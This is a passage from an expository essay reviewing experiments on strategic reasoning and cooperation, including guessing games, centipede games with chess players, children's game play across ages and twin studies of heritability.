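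A theorist might instead start from 100 and rule out every number above 67, then every number above 44 (because nobody sensible will go over 67), then every number above 30. Nagel found that the guesses fitted a starting point of 50 much better than one of 100. People seem to have imagined a typical guess and responded to it, without first ruling out guesses that no rational person could make.

Two-thirds of the average in the first round was about 25, so a guess of 22, which takes two steps of reasoning, was close to ideal, and a perfect logician who guessed 0 would have lost. We can't tell from a guess of 22 how far a person can reason. She may be unable to go beyond two steps, or she may be able to continue indefinitely but expect the others to stop after one.

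Guesses then fell quickly. These are the median guesses in the four groups that aimed for two-thirds of the average:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 33 | 29 | 14 | 10 |
| Second group | 35 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| Third group | 28 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Fourth group | 33 | 20 | 12.5 | 8 |

Guesses fell mostly because players started from the previous round's average, which kept dropping, instead of from 50, and not because they learned to reason further ahead. Measured from the new starting point, two steps remained the most common choice in every later round. Some players may also have begun to reason further ahead, since the share taking three steps rose from 12 to 25% between rounds two and four.

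Nagel preferred an explanation that requires hardly any reasoning about other people. Suppose a player guessed 60% of the previous average when 50% would have won. Next time she will probably aim for a smaller fraction, just as a player who aimed too low will probably aim for a larger one. Among players who hadn't won the previous round, 73% of choices fitted this rule. Groups can thus approach equilibrium much as Binmore describes, with players correcting their last mistake.

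### Who learns faster

In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) gave 780 students at the University of Arizona half an hour of visual pattern puzzles, a standard test of how well people solve unfamiliar problems. They split the students in each session into a top and a bottom half by score. Groups of three then played ten rounds of the guessing game, with a target of 70% of the average and $6 for the winner of each round. Everyone knew which half the other two players came from.

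In the first round the two halves guessed almost the same, 42.9 on average in the top half and 43.6 in the bottom. Gill and Prowse mention two earlier one-shot experiments in which high scorers guessed lower, so this may not be true in general. A difference appeared with practice, and by round ten the average guess was 4.3 in groups made up entirely of top-half students and 8.2 in groups from the bottom half. In the last two rounds, all three players chose 0 in 29% of cases in the top-half groups and 13% in the bottom-half groups. When students from both halves played each other, those in the top half earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds.

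Gill and Prowse estimated how many steps the students took from the previous round's average. When playing opponents from their own half, top-half students took 1.97 steps on average and bottom-half students took 1.63. Top-half students took fewer steps, 1.76, when some of their opponents came from the bottom half, but bottom-half students made no reliable adjustment to their opponents. Adjusting to how well an opponent is likely to think is game-theoretic reasoning in the full sense, and here it depended on the player's general problem-solving ability. The differences are small, though, and they come from a statistical model of the choices rather than direct observation of the students' thoughts.

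Among 270 students who filled in personality questionnaires, the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones also chose numbers closer to equilibrium and earned more, although test scores had a larger effect. Gill and Prowse suggest that agreeable people may be better at working out what others think.

### How reasoning varies with the game

People who reason two steps ahead in a guessing game might do much better or worse in other games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used a computer to generate 1,208 two-person games. Each player had two options, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs varied widely from game to game. The researchers collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 Americans, who each played 20 games online. Players had a new partner for each game and saw no results until the end, so they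 couldn't learn from how earlier games turned out.

In many of these games, the number of steps you reason through can change your choice. Suppose option A earns you 40 points or 10, depending on what the other player chooses, while option B always earns you 20. If you treat the other player's choice as a coin toss, you take one step and pick A, which earns 25 on average. If you see from the other player's payoffs that he earns more by making the choice that leaves you with 10, you take two steps and pick B.

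The researchers trained a neural network, a program that finds patterns in examples, to predict from the payoffs what share of people would choose each option. They then scored theories against it, with 0% for predicting no better than an even split and 100% for predicting as well as the network. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, but a theory can score that low even when most people choose the equilibrium option. In a game with a single equilibrium, the theory predicts that everyone will choose it, so if 75% of people do, the prediction is off by 25 percentage points, the same error as predicting an even split.

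A model in which people take one step, dislike risk and sometimes make errors scored 82%. The best models also let some features of people's reasoning change from game to game. One fixed the number of steps at two but let the amount of error vary, both in a player's own choices and in those she expected from others, and scored 96%. Letting the mix of steps vary too raised the score only to 97%. The games seem to have differed more in how reliably people found the best reply than in how far ahead they tried to look. The models predict group percentages, which a mixture of shallow and deep thinkers could also produce, so they can't show that each person takes two steps.

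Zhu and colleagues then built an index of complexity from features of the payoffs, including how many steps it takes to reach the equilibrium, how hard the two options are to compare and how unequal the players' payoffs are. In more complex games, people's choices depended less on which option was better. In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, players also took longer over complex games and felt less sure of their answers. These correlations were modest, between 0.2 and 0.25. The bonus was at most 50 cents, so some players may not have thought a difficult table was worth working out. Whatever the reason, the same person can seem good at strategy in one game and bad at it in the next, so failure in a single game is weak evidence that people lack the capacity.

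### The centipede game

The economist Robert Rosenthal proposed the centipede game in 1981 to show that backward induction can lead to conclusions that hardly anyone would follow. Two players take turns. Each can stop the game and take the larger share of the money, or pass, which doubles the total. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used these payoffs:

| Turn | Who decides | First player gets if the game stops here | Second player gets |
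|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $4 | $1 |
| 2 | Second player | $2 | $8 |
| 3 | First player | $16 | $4 |
| 4 | Second player | $8 | $32 |
| 5 | First player | $64 | $16 |
| 6 | Second player | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | | $256 | $64 |

At turn six, the second player gets $128 by stopping and $64 by passing, so she stops. The first player can foresee this at turn five and stops there, taking $64 rather than ending up with $32. The same argument applies at every earlier turn, so the first player should stop on the first turn. The two then leave with $5 in total, although they would have had $320 if both had always passed.

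In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's 1992 experiments, only 37 of 662 centipede games ended at the first turn, according to *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016). Perhaps most people can't reason backward through that many moves. Chess players spend years practising similar reasoning, so for *Field Centipedes* (2009), Palacios-Huerta and Volij had highly ranked players play the game against each other. This time 69% of first players ended the game at the first turn, including all 26 Grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

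Levitt and colleagues copied this design as closely as they could at two American chess tournaments in 2008. Only 4 of the 102 players who moved first stopped on their first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did.

They measured the players' skill separately, with a game called race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. If you bring the total to 90, your opponent can't reach 100, and you can reach it on your next turn whatever he adds. By the same logic, you can get to 90 if you first reach 80, and so on back to 10. The second player can therefore always win by bringing the total to 10 on her first move. She doesn't need to trust her opponent or guess what he is thinking, and because only one player wins anything, they have no reason to cooperate.

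In 57% of the pairs, one player took control at 10 and never lost it. Fifteen people made no mistakes in this game or in a harder version of it. Ten of them could have stopped the centipede game at the first turn, but all ten passed. They could evidently reason backward but decided not to act on that reasoning.

### Why a good reasoner might pass

If the first player stops at turn one, she gets $4. If she passes and her opponent stops, she gets $2, but if her opponent passes too, she can stop at turn three and take $16. If *q* is the chance that her opponent passes, passing earns her at least 2 + 14*q* dollars on average, which is more than $4 when *q* is above one in seven. Someone who cares only about money and reasons perfectly should stop only if she is at least 86% sure that her opponent would stop next.

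At the American tournaments, only about a tenth of the games ended at turn two. First players who passed at turn one won $44.85 on average, so stopping there for $4 was an expensive mistake. Stopping would have been the better choice if every opponent had planned to stop at turn two. Two equally skilled groups can therefore play in opposite ways, with the players in each correctly predicting what the others in their group will do.

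Palacios-Huerta and Volij also emphasised what players believe about each other, and their laboratory experiments support this. Chess players stopped at once less often against students than against other chess players. Games between students and chess players reached the backward-induction outcome ten times as often as games between students. Chess players can still reason backward when they face a student, but they expect different play. Everyone played ten games, so the players may have learned some of this behaviour during the experiment.

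Beliefs don't explain why two similar groups of chess masters had such different expectations. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often agree on a draw in advance or arrange to share their winnings. One Grandmaster who reached the end of the game said of his opponent, "this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." But the players in the earlier experiment also played in tournaments and presumably knew the same customs.

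Some players were also generous. Of those who reached turn six, 37% passed, giving up $64 so that the other player would get $224 more. No prediction about the other player's next move can justify this, because the other player has no choices left. Passing makes sense for anyone who values a dollar for the other player at more than about 29 cents of their own. But these players had already passed twice, so they were probably kinder than average. Iriberri and colleagues had people play 16 different centipede games, designed so that altruism, limited reasoning and error would lead to different choices. They concluded that altruism explained very little. Most departures from equilibrium fitted either limited reasoning or a tendency to make errors, depending on the person. Brocas and Carrillo (2022) report in *The centipede game at school* that, from middle school on, pupils who can reason backward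 choose not to stop at once, so beliefs about others seem to matter among the young as well.

### From the chessboard and the penalty spot to the laboratory

In the harder version of race to 100, players could add any number from 1 to 10. The logic is the same, but the totals to aim for are 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. Only 13% of pairs solved this version at the first opportunity, compared with 57% for the easier one, and nearly two-thirds didn't solve it until the total had reached 78 or more. The round numbers in the easier game probably gave many players a hint. Years of reasoning backward in chess did not reliably help people do the same in an unfamiliar number game.

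Some learning carried over between games. Nearly 30% of pairs solved the harder race by the number 12 if they had played the easier one first, about twice the share among pairs who hadn't. Playing the centipede game first seemed to make pairs worse at the harder race, cutting the share who solved it on the first move from 20% to 6%. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the centipede game put people in a cooperative frame of mind or tired them.

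Researchers have a similar dispute about footballers. A penalty kick is a form of matching pennies, because the kicker wants to send the ball where the goalkeeper doesn't dive. In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) asked professionals to play a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals played very close to equilibrium. Their options earned what the theory predicts, and their earlier choices didn't help predict the next one.

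Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tested professionals again and found little sign that their experience helped. To find out why, they had professionals play against programmed computers and fill in questionnaires. They concluded that the professionals most likely couldn't transfer their skill at being unpredictable to an unfamiliar setting. Alternatively, the skill may have been imperfect to begin with. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, argue from American baseball and football records that professionals depart from equilibrium even in their own sports.

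FORRT's replication catalogue lists no other attempt to repeat the result with footballers. Palacios-Huerta and Volij wrote both papers in which experts play as the theory predicts, and Steven Levitt co-wrote all three papers with contrary results, so results from other researchers would be especially useful.

A footballer who is unpredictable at the penalty spot but not in the laboratory has learned a routine for one situation, perhaps with no more idea of why it works than the mice had at their water spouts. Someone with a general skill would do well at an unfamiliar game before getting any feedback, and would still do well if the experimenter changed the numbers or the story. She would also adapt her play to her opponent, as the top-half students did in the guessing game.

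By that standard, most of the expertise in these experiments was fairly specific to the game people had learned. The clearest transfer was between two versions of the same race. However, Levitt and colleagues cite work by Uri Gneezy, Aldo Rustichini and Alexander Vostroknutov in which people who played such races many times switched from reasoning forward to reasoning backward, which is closer to learning a method than to memorising moves.

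If a skill works only where people have practised it, they almost certainly learned it there. A skill that also helps on the first attempt at a new game is harder to trace, because it could be inborn or well taught. To tell which, researchers need to compare people with different amounts of experience or training, such as young children and adults, or students before and after an economics course.

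## Children from three to sixteen

Young children have had no lessons in game theory and only a few years of dealing with other people, so if they cooperate or reason strategically, they can do so without being taught the theory. Experiments suggest that these two abilities develop at different ages. Kindergarten children already respond to how a partner has treated them, while the ability to work out another player's best move develops mostly between about five and eleven.

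### Cooperation in kindergarten

Bašić, Bindra and colleagues (2024), in *The roots of cooperation*, had 929 children aged three to six play a five-round prisoner's dilemma in Austrian kindergartens. The children played on tablets, heard recorded instructions through headphones and saw their partners only as cartoon figures. In each round, a child could keep one token or give the partner two. Every token bought a small present, such as a balloon or some candy. These were the payoffs in tokens, with your own first:

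| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You keep** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each child played one of four versions. In the control version, children had a new partner every round and knew nothing about the partner's earlier choices. In the second version, children also changed partners but were told what each new partner had done so far. In the third version, two children stayed together for all five rounds. The fourth version was like the control, except that an outside child could give up a token to wipe out the round's earnings of a child who kept her token. These outside children had made their decisions earlier, in other kindergartens.

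Without punishment, cooperation was 29% in the control, 24% when children knew a new partner's record and 28% when they stayed with the same partner. It was 68% when a third child could punish. These figures cover the 814 children who could share out the tokens correctly in practice rounds, and including the others made little difference.

With the threat of punishment, keeping the token was no longer a dominant strategy. Because 55% of the third children punished, keeping earned an average of 1.35 tokens if the partner gave and 0.45 if the partner kept, while giving earned 2 and 0. Giving was the better choice if more than about 41% of partners gave, and more than that did. A child who wanted as many presents as possible therefore had a reason to predict what both the partner and the third child would do.

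Probably few of them made such predictions. Bašić and colleagues point out that 64% gave in the first round, before anyone could have punished them, compared with 21 to 23% in the other versions. But the children had already seen cartoon monkeys punish keeping in two of the four practice rounds. The third child could punish only keeping, so the rules also made it fairly clear which choice was naughty, and children of this age know that being naughty tends to get them punished. Actual punishment had an effect too. Among children who had just kept their token, 61% gave in the next round if they had lost their earnings and 35% if they hadn't.

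Repetition and reputation didn't raise average cooperation, but they affected whom the children cooperated with. The researchers gave each partner a score, adding one point each time the partner had given and subtracting one each time the partner had kept. When two children stayed together, each extra point raised a child's chance of giving by about five percentage points. Bašić and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation exists at age three. But this analysis combined all the age groups, and some children in the youngest group had already turned four, so the evidence is stronger for kindergarten children in general than for three-year-olds.

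Conditional cooperation requires someone to give first. Suppose a partner either gives until betrayed or always keeps. With a partner who gives until betrayed, a child who gives in all five rounds gets 10 tokens, and a child who always keeps gets 7 (3 in the first round and 1 in each of the others). With a partner who always keeps, a child who gives once and then stops gets 4 tokens, and a child who always keeps gets 5. Giving first therefore earns more on average only if the chance of meeting a partner who gives until betrayed exceeds one in four. Just over a fifth of the children gave in the first round, which is less than one in four, so the others weren't obviously making a mistake.

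The day before the game, the researchers tested the children's theory of mind, which Heyes calls mind-reading. In the test, two dolls hide a ball together, one leaves, and the other moves the ball. The child then says where the doll that left will look for it. In the youngest group 56% answered correctly, and in the oldest 82%, but a child's answer hardly predicted how much the child cooperated. Responding to a partner's past behaviour takes some memory, but it doesn't require any idea of what the partner believes.

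Scores on a set of pattern puzzles mattered more. High scorers distinguished more sharply between the versions, rather than simply cooperating more or less than others. An increase of one standard deviation in the score widened the gap between the punishment version and the control by about nine percentage points. Similarly, among the adults who played against the computer in Duffy and colleagues' study, high scorers adjusted more to the chance of another round.

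### Cooperating for the sake of later rounds

By ten or eleven, children cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. In *The shadow of the future promotes cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Blake, Rand and colleagues (2015) tested 64 American pupils with an average age of 11.6, who played anonymously on laptops. Some classes played six rounds at a time with the same partner, and others got a new partner every round. Those who kept the same partner cooperated more, even in the first round, before they had seen how their partner would play. They seem to have responded to the prospect of meeting again, unlike the kindergarten children.

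Their later choices fit conditional cooperation fairly well. After a round in which both players had cooperated, 53% cooperated again. Only 11% cooperated again after their partner had defected. The children knew that each game lasted six rounds, but they didn't cooperate significantly less in the last one. In contrast, the adults in Embrey and colleagues' eight-round games cooperated less near the end even in their first five games. The pupils apparently understood that future rounds are a reason to cooperate, but didn't take into account that no rounds followed the last one. The sample was small, and the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individuals to the two versions, so the classes may have differed to begin with.

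Bašić and colleagues infer from these and a few other experiments that repetition starts to raise cooperation between the ages of six and ten. Their guess is reasonable, but it relies on comparing different games in different countries. Cooperation itself does not change consistently with age. Fe and Gill (2018), in *Cognitive Skills and the Development of Strategic Sophistication*, list experiments in which it rose with age, fell with age or stayed the same. They also describe a public goods experiment by William Harbaugh and Kate Krause in which contributions increased from round to round among younger children but declined among older ones, as they usually do among adults.

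These games can't show whether a child cooperates out of kindness or to get cooperation in return. The economists Isabelle Brocas, Juan Carrillo and Niree Kodaverdian tried to separate the two motives in an experiment summarised on VoxEU. Two players take turns choosing between a fair split, which gives each of them 4 points, and a selfish one, which gives the chooser 6 and the partner 1. Over two turns, each player gets 8 points if both choose the fair split and 7 if both choose the selfish one. A player who chooses the fair split gives up 2 points now and can gain from it only if the partner returns the favour.

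Altruism, which the researchers measured with a separate task, rose during the school years and then declined. Among people who showed little altruism, the share who opened with the fair split kept rising with age, and strategic giving improved noticeably at around twelve. Two age groups can therefore make the same generous choice for different reasons, and a good deal of development may occur even when the cooperation rate stays flat.

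### Shapes, colours and letters

In *Steps of Reasoning in Children and Adolescents*, Brocas and Carrillo (2021) studied reasoning on its own by designing a game in which even a kind player has no reason to depart from the best choice. Three players each have three objects, and every object has a shape, a colour and a letter. All three choose an object at the same time. Player 3 earns points by matching one feature of an extra object that everyone can see. Player 2 has to match a feature of player 3's choice, and player 1 has to match a feature of player 2's choice.

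Marginal Revolution's *Are You More Strategic than a Fifth Grader?* (2021), a post on an economics blog, describes one round. The extra object is a blue square with an A, and player 3 has to match its shape. She has only one square, a red one with a C, so she chooses it without thinking about anyone else. Player 2 has to match the colour of player 3's choice. He can't see that choice, but he can work out that it will be the red square, so he picks his own red object, a triangle with a B. Player 1 has to match player 2's letter, so she must work out what player 2 will conclude about player 3 and then pick her object with a B.

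A random choice is right a third of the time. Each person played 18 rounds, six in each role, so the researchers could see how many steps of reasoning that person could manage. Hardly anyone succeeded as players 3 and 2 but failed as player 1, though the researchers had expected some people to. Most people either chose correctly in all three roles or did so only as player 3, where they had a dominant strategy.

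The main sample included 234 pupils from third to eleventh grade at a private school in Los Angeles. Correct choices in the two harder roles became more common until about fifth grade, when pupils are ten or eleven, and then levelled off. Some of the youngest pupils got everything right, while some university students succeeded only as player 3. *How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* (2021), a post from Sex, Drugs and Economics, reports that pupils at a public school did worse overall, and that there too the sixth, seventh and eighth grades performed alike. It also notes that the university students did better than the eleventh graders, which is odd if development stops at eleven. Perhaps universities admit people who are good at such tasks.

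In a guessing game, a good reasoner may avoid the equilibrium because she expects the others to miss it. This game doesn't have that problem. Even if player 1 doubts player 2, the object with a B is still her best choice, unless she thinks he is more likely to make one particular mistake than to get the answer right. A wrong choice is therefore better evidence of a failure to reason than it is in a guessing game.

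People who could take one step could nearly always take two, so the hard part seems to be realizing that you have to start with the other player's decision. This also makes it less likely that the adults in Nagel's guessing game stopped after one or two steps because they couldn't go further. More likely, many expected other people to stop.

### Starting with the other player's problem

Four-year-olds can sometimes manage this step if an adult points them towards it. Brocas and Carrillo (2020), in *Iterative dominance in young children*, gave four simple games to 122 children aged four to seven at another private school in Los Angeles. In one game, the experimenter had a triangle, a star, a circle and a moon, each a different colour, and won by choosing a shape that fitted one of two puzzles. One puzzle needed a star and the other a rhombus, so the experimenter had to choose the star. The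 child won by playing a card of the same colour as the experimenter's shape. The star was blue, so the child needed to play the blue card.

The game needs only one step of reasoning about the other player, but that step didn't come naturally to any age group. Before choosing a card, half of the children had to say what they thought the experimenter would do, and this helped in every age group. So some of the children who failed without the question could do the reasoning but didn't think to. But in another game, where both players won if their cards had different colours, asking children about their partner first made them less likely to find the solution. Brocas and Carrillo suspect that the question made the children stick to a wrong first guess.

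The age at which children succeed depends heavily on the task. In a study of 104 children, Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello (2015) found that six-year-olds trying to coordinate with another child took into account the other child's mistaken beliefs, including mistaken beliefs about what they themselves believed. This is a fairly advanced form of mind-reading, yet many children of that age still struggle to find the blue card.

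In *Children's strategic theory of mind* (2014), Itai Sher, Melissa Koenig and Aldo Rustichini compared children aged three to nine with adults in two games. In one, players tried to undercut each other to win stickers, and by age seven children chose the equilibrium on their first move. In the other, players could deceive each other. The equilibrium required mixing choices at random, and children moved towards it only with experience. After seven, children also seemed to look further ahead, possibly to build cooperation that would benefit both players.

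Fe and Gill point out that the children's opponent in both games was an experimenter who followed a fixed rule and wasn't trying to win. The children could therefore have improved over several rounds by getting used to that person's habits, much as the mice got used to the computer. The first moves in the sticker game are better evidence, since the children had nothing to get used to yet.

### Judging how well others reason

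Fe and Gill tested 730 children aged five to twelve with a simplified version of a game by the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. In the original adult version, two people each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. Anyone who asks for exactly one less than the other person gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 requires no thought about the other person, 19 is the best reply to 20, and 18 is the best reply to 19. The children changed opponents and got no feedback between games, so they couldn't learn from earlier results.

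Children who scored well on pattern puzzles were more likely to choose the best reply to what other children actually did, as were children who scored well on questions about what characters in a story thought. The two scores were only weakly related, so each ability seems to contribute separately. In one game, the researchers told the children how well their opponent had done on the puzzles. Older children, aged eight to twelve, more often reasoned two steps against a high scorer than against a low scorer. This is game-theoretic reasoning in the full sense, and it is impressive at that age, since only the top half of Gill and Prowse's university students reliably adjusted to their opponents.

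Theory of mind thus predicted success in a competitive game, although it had hardly predicted cooperation in the Austrian kindergartens. The tests and ages differed, but the contrast makes sense, since a player can't choose a best reply in Fe and Gill's game without some idea of what the other will ask for. Theory of mind also matters when children judge whether someone meant to be generous. In another of Fe and Gill's games, one child split something equally with another. Sometimes the alternative to an equal split would have favoured the splitter, which made the equal split generous, and sometimes it would have favoured the receiver. Older children and those with better theory of mind took this into account when they responded, but puzzle scores didn't predict whether children did so.

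In the centipede game, judging the other player well can matter more than logic, because stopping at once is right only if the other player is very likely to stop next. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Why do children pass in the centipede game?*, had children and adolescents aged eight to sixteen play it. The ability to reason backward grew gradually with age. Young children who could reason this way tended to overestimate how many of their peers could too, so they applied backward reasoning when it didn't benefit them. Older participants were better at choosing the best reply to what they expected others to do.

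The older children earned less because their games ended sooner on average, before the pot had grown as large. Many of the youngest pupils passed because they couldn't see the argument for stopping, and so together they made money that shrewder players missed. Earnings are therefore a poor measure of how well a group reasons in a game like this.

This kind of judgement may keep developing after logical reasoning has levelled off. *Reading Minds to Win* (Alfonso, Brañas Garza and colleagues, 2025) found that the use of profitable strategies rose steadily between the ages of eight and eighteen among 1,662 participants in a game where each player had private information. The fifth-grade plateau may therefore apply only to games as simple as the one with shapes and letters.

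### Is early skill innate?

Brocas and Carrillo write that some very young participants in the shapes game "display an innate ability to play at equilibrium". Their experiment shows that some eight-year-olds can play at equilibrium, most likely without having heard of the concept. But it can't rule out that they learned to do so from years of playing games and dealing with parents and friends.

Sex, Drugs and Economics describes a match between its author, an economist, and the author's son. They played the "Game of 21", which works like the race to 100, except that players add 1 or 2 at a time and the target is 21. The son won easily because he already knew to land on a multiple of three whenever possible. Someone who saw only the result could easily have concluded that he had a gift for backward induction.

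Even among adults, a little practice can help a lot. Martin Dufwenberg, Ramya Sundaram and David Butler had people play this game after a shorter version that ended at 6. When they moved second, the winning position, they played 37% of their games perfectly, compared with 21% for people who started with the long version. Many children get similar practice. *The determinants of strategic thinking in preschool children* mentions that tic-tac-toe is popular among preschoolers, and warns that children's apparent sophistication in many experiments may come from their culture or from copying others. Some children also practise at school. According to Fe and Gill, more than four million pupils have taken part in Mind Lab, a programme that teaches thinking skills through strategy games.

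In *The evolution of choice and learning in the two-person beauty contest game*, Brocas and Carrillo (2020) observed some of this learning directly. They presented the guessing game in pictures and had people from kindergarten age to adulthood play it twice in pairs. On the first attempt, 17.9% of five-year-olds and 61.4% of ten-year-olds made the equilibrium choice, and the share was stable after that age. This game is easier than Nagel's because it has only two players. In the version with numbers, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower guess, so a player who chooses 0 can't lose and doesn't need to predict the other's guess.

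Children of all ages improved on the second attempt, especially if their opponent had made the equilibrium choice on the first. The youngest improved least, mainly because they had met fewer opponents who made that choice. Some of the older children's advantage may therefore come from spending their days with others their age, whose better play they can learn from. But the children may only have copied a choice that had worked for someone else. A second game with its equilibrium in a different place would show whether they had understood the choice.

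The timing of the improvement doesn't settle the question either. Reasoning in the shapes game improved up to about fifth grade, which could be due to brain development or to schooling, since children of the same age in the same city learn much the same things each year. According to Marginal Revolution, pupils from better-off families did better in the game, which could be due to their schools, their homes or their genes. Fe, Gill and Prowse (2019), an expanded version of Fe and Gill's study, contains evidence that spending more on schools improves children's theory of mind, so at least one ingredient of strategic reasoning appears to respond to the environment.

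All these studies compare different children of different ages, so they can't show whether a child grasps the shapes game suddenly or improves gradually. Following the same children for several years could show this, but it would still be hard to separate the effects of age and experience, because each child would get older and gain experience at the same time.

School starting dates could help separate the effects of schooling from those of maturation. The Austrian kindergartens, for example, sort children into year groups by whether they were born before or after the end of August. Where schools use a similar rule, children born a few days apart can start school a year apart. Researchers could give the shapes game on the same day to children born just before and just after the cutoff, who would be almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling. If the children with more schooling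 did much better on average, maturation couldn't explain the difference. If both groups did equally well, school would matter little, although experience outside school might still matter.

A training experiment could also test that. Researchers would randomly assign some six-year-olds to spend several months on games that require predicting an opponent, with regular questions about the opponent's next move. The others would spend the same amount of time on single-player puzzles. Months later, all of them would play an unfamiliar game without feedback. If the trained six-year-olds did as well as untrained ten-year-olds, experience could account for most of the usual improvement. If the same training helped little at six but a lot at nine, that would be good evidence that maturation limits what children can learn.

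The test game would also have to distinguish reasoning from imitation. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* uses a suitable one, a sticker bargaining game that children play after a demonstration by two adults. One player divides four stickers between two baskets, then the second player picks a basket and the first player gets the other. If the second player wants as many stickers as possible, the first player should put two in each basket. The researchers varied how the adults divided the stickers, what the second adult preferred and whether the children could see the division. The first adult also performed pointless actions each time, such as tapping every sticker twice. A child who taps the stickers and repeats the adult's division is probably imitating, while a child who changes the division to suit what the other player wants is reasoning about the game.

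## Twins and chimpanzees

Twin studies avoid the problem of separating age from experience because the twins in each pair are the same age. Researchers compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share less of their DNA. Studies of chimpanzees instead test whether we share an ability with our closest relatives.

### How twin studies work

Identical twins have practically the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins behave more alike than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason.

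Suppose researchers ask twins for the lowest offer they would accept in the ultimatum game. The answers correlate at 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 a perfect match. If *G* is the contribution of genes and *S* is the contribution of a shared upbringing, then *G* + *S* = 0.5 for identical twins, who share all of both. Fraternal twins share half of the genetic part, so *G*/2 + *S* = 0.3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *G*/2 = 0.2, so *G* = 0.4. Heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations, or 40%. The shared upbringing accounts for 10% of the variation in answers, and the other 50% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including moods and mistakes.

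People who play games as inconsistently as many of Gächter and colleagues' students did can't closely match their twins' choices, which lowers heritability estimates.

The formula assumes that parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins, at least in ways that affect the behaviour. If they do treat identical twins more alike in those ways, heritability estimates will be too high. For example, if this added 0.1 to the correlation between identical twins, the formula would double it, raising the estimate by 20 percentage points.

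### Twins in games about fairness and trust

In 2007 Björn Wallace, David Cesarini and two colleagues had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game for money. National Geographic's *Genes affect our likelihood to punish unfair play* reports a sample of 329 pairs and a heritability of 42% for responders' behaviour. Growing up in the same home made very little difference. But with 329 pairs split evenly between identical and fraternal twins, the simple formula for heritability would have a margin of error of around 40 percentage points. Researchers get narrower ranges by fitting statistical models that make further assumptions.

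*Heritability of Cooperative Behavior in the Trust Game* (2008), by David Cesarini, Christopher Dawes and colleagues, combined two studies of several hundred twins each, one in Sweden and one in the United States. In the trust game, the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Estimated heritability was between 10 and 20% for both decisions, with wide margins of error.

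Later results vary. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (2015), Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues asked twins how much they would put into a common pot if they didn't know what the others gave, and how much they would put in if the others gave particular amounts. Heritability was fairly small throughout, but larger when the others gave a lot, which is also when a free rider and a conditional cooperator behave most differently.

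Researchers who measured trust by questionnaire disagree even more. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma studied 1,012 people and reported their result in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (2014). In *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* (2016), Wootton, Davis and colleagues estimated the heritability of general trust at 57% among more than 7,000 British twins. The second sample was much larger, but it consisted of teenagers, and heritability can change with age.

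A twin study from 2024, *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, comes a little closer to strategic behaviour, because it estimated how quickly responders in an ultimatum game revised their idea of a fair offer. It also shows how fragile heritability estimates are. For people's initial idea of a fair offer, the correlation was 0.62 between identical twins and 0.22 between fraternal twins. The simple formula gives a heritability of 80%, which is impossible under its own assumptions, because heritability can't exceed the correlation between identical twins. The researchers' full model gave 41%, with a range from 1 to 59%. Assuming that shared upbringing had no effect narrowed the range to 18 to 59%. For the speed of revision, the full model gave 25%, with a range from 0 to 55%.

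Attempts to find the genes responsible have had little success. *No Association between Oxytocin Receptor (OXTR) Gene Polymorphisms and Experimentally Elicited Social Preferences* (2010) tested nine variants of a gene that earlier work had linked to generosity. Among 684 Swedish twins, none of the nine was significantly associated with behavior in the trust game or with how much people gave away when the recipient had no say.

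I think a more important limitation is that hardly any of this evidence concerns game-theoretic reasoning. The responder in the ultimatum game and the second player in the trust game already know what the other player did, so they have nothing to predict. The first player in the trust game does have to predict the second player's response, but the amount sent also depends on generosity and willingness to take risks. A better study would give twins a task like Brocas and Carrillo's game with shapes, colours and letters. It would probably find some heritability, because twin studies regularly find it for cognitive ability, and people who do well on pattern puzzles learn faster in guessing games.

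### Heritable but learned, shared but not heritable

Even a high figure from such a study wouldn't show that strategic reasoning is innate. Suppose a girl inherits a cheerful temperament, so strangers treat her kindly and she learns to trust them. Her identical twin has the same temperament and learns the same lesson, while a fraternal twin with a gloomier temperament may not. The formula counts the resulting difference in trust as genetic, although each girl learned from experience how far to trust strangers.

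The heritability estimate also depends on the population. If every child received the same schooling, one source of differences would disappear and genes would account for a larger share of the rest, so heritability would rise even though no one's genes had changed.

Practically everyone chooses High in the Hi-Lo game, so the choice would have a heritability near zero, just as having two legs does. This would be true whether people are born with the reasoning behind the choice or learn it in childhood. Heritability is also weak evidence about evolution. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out, in a passage quoted in Natural Rationality's *The Ultimatum Game* (2007), that heritability measures variation around an average. It is not direct evidence of how the average came about.

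### Chimpanzees play hide-and-seek

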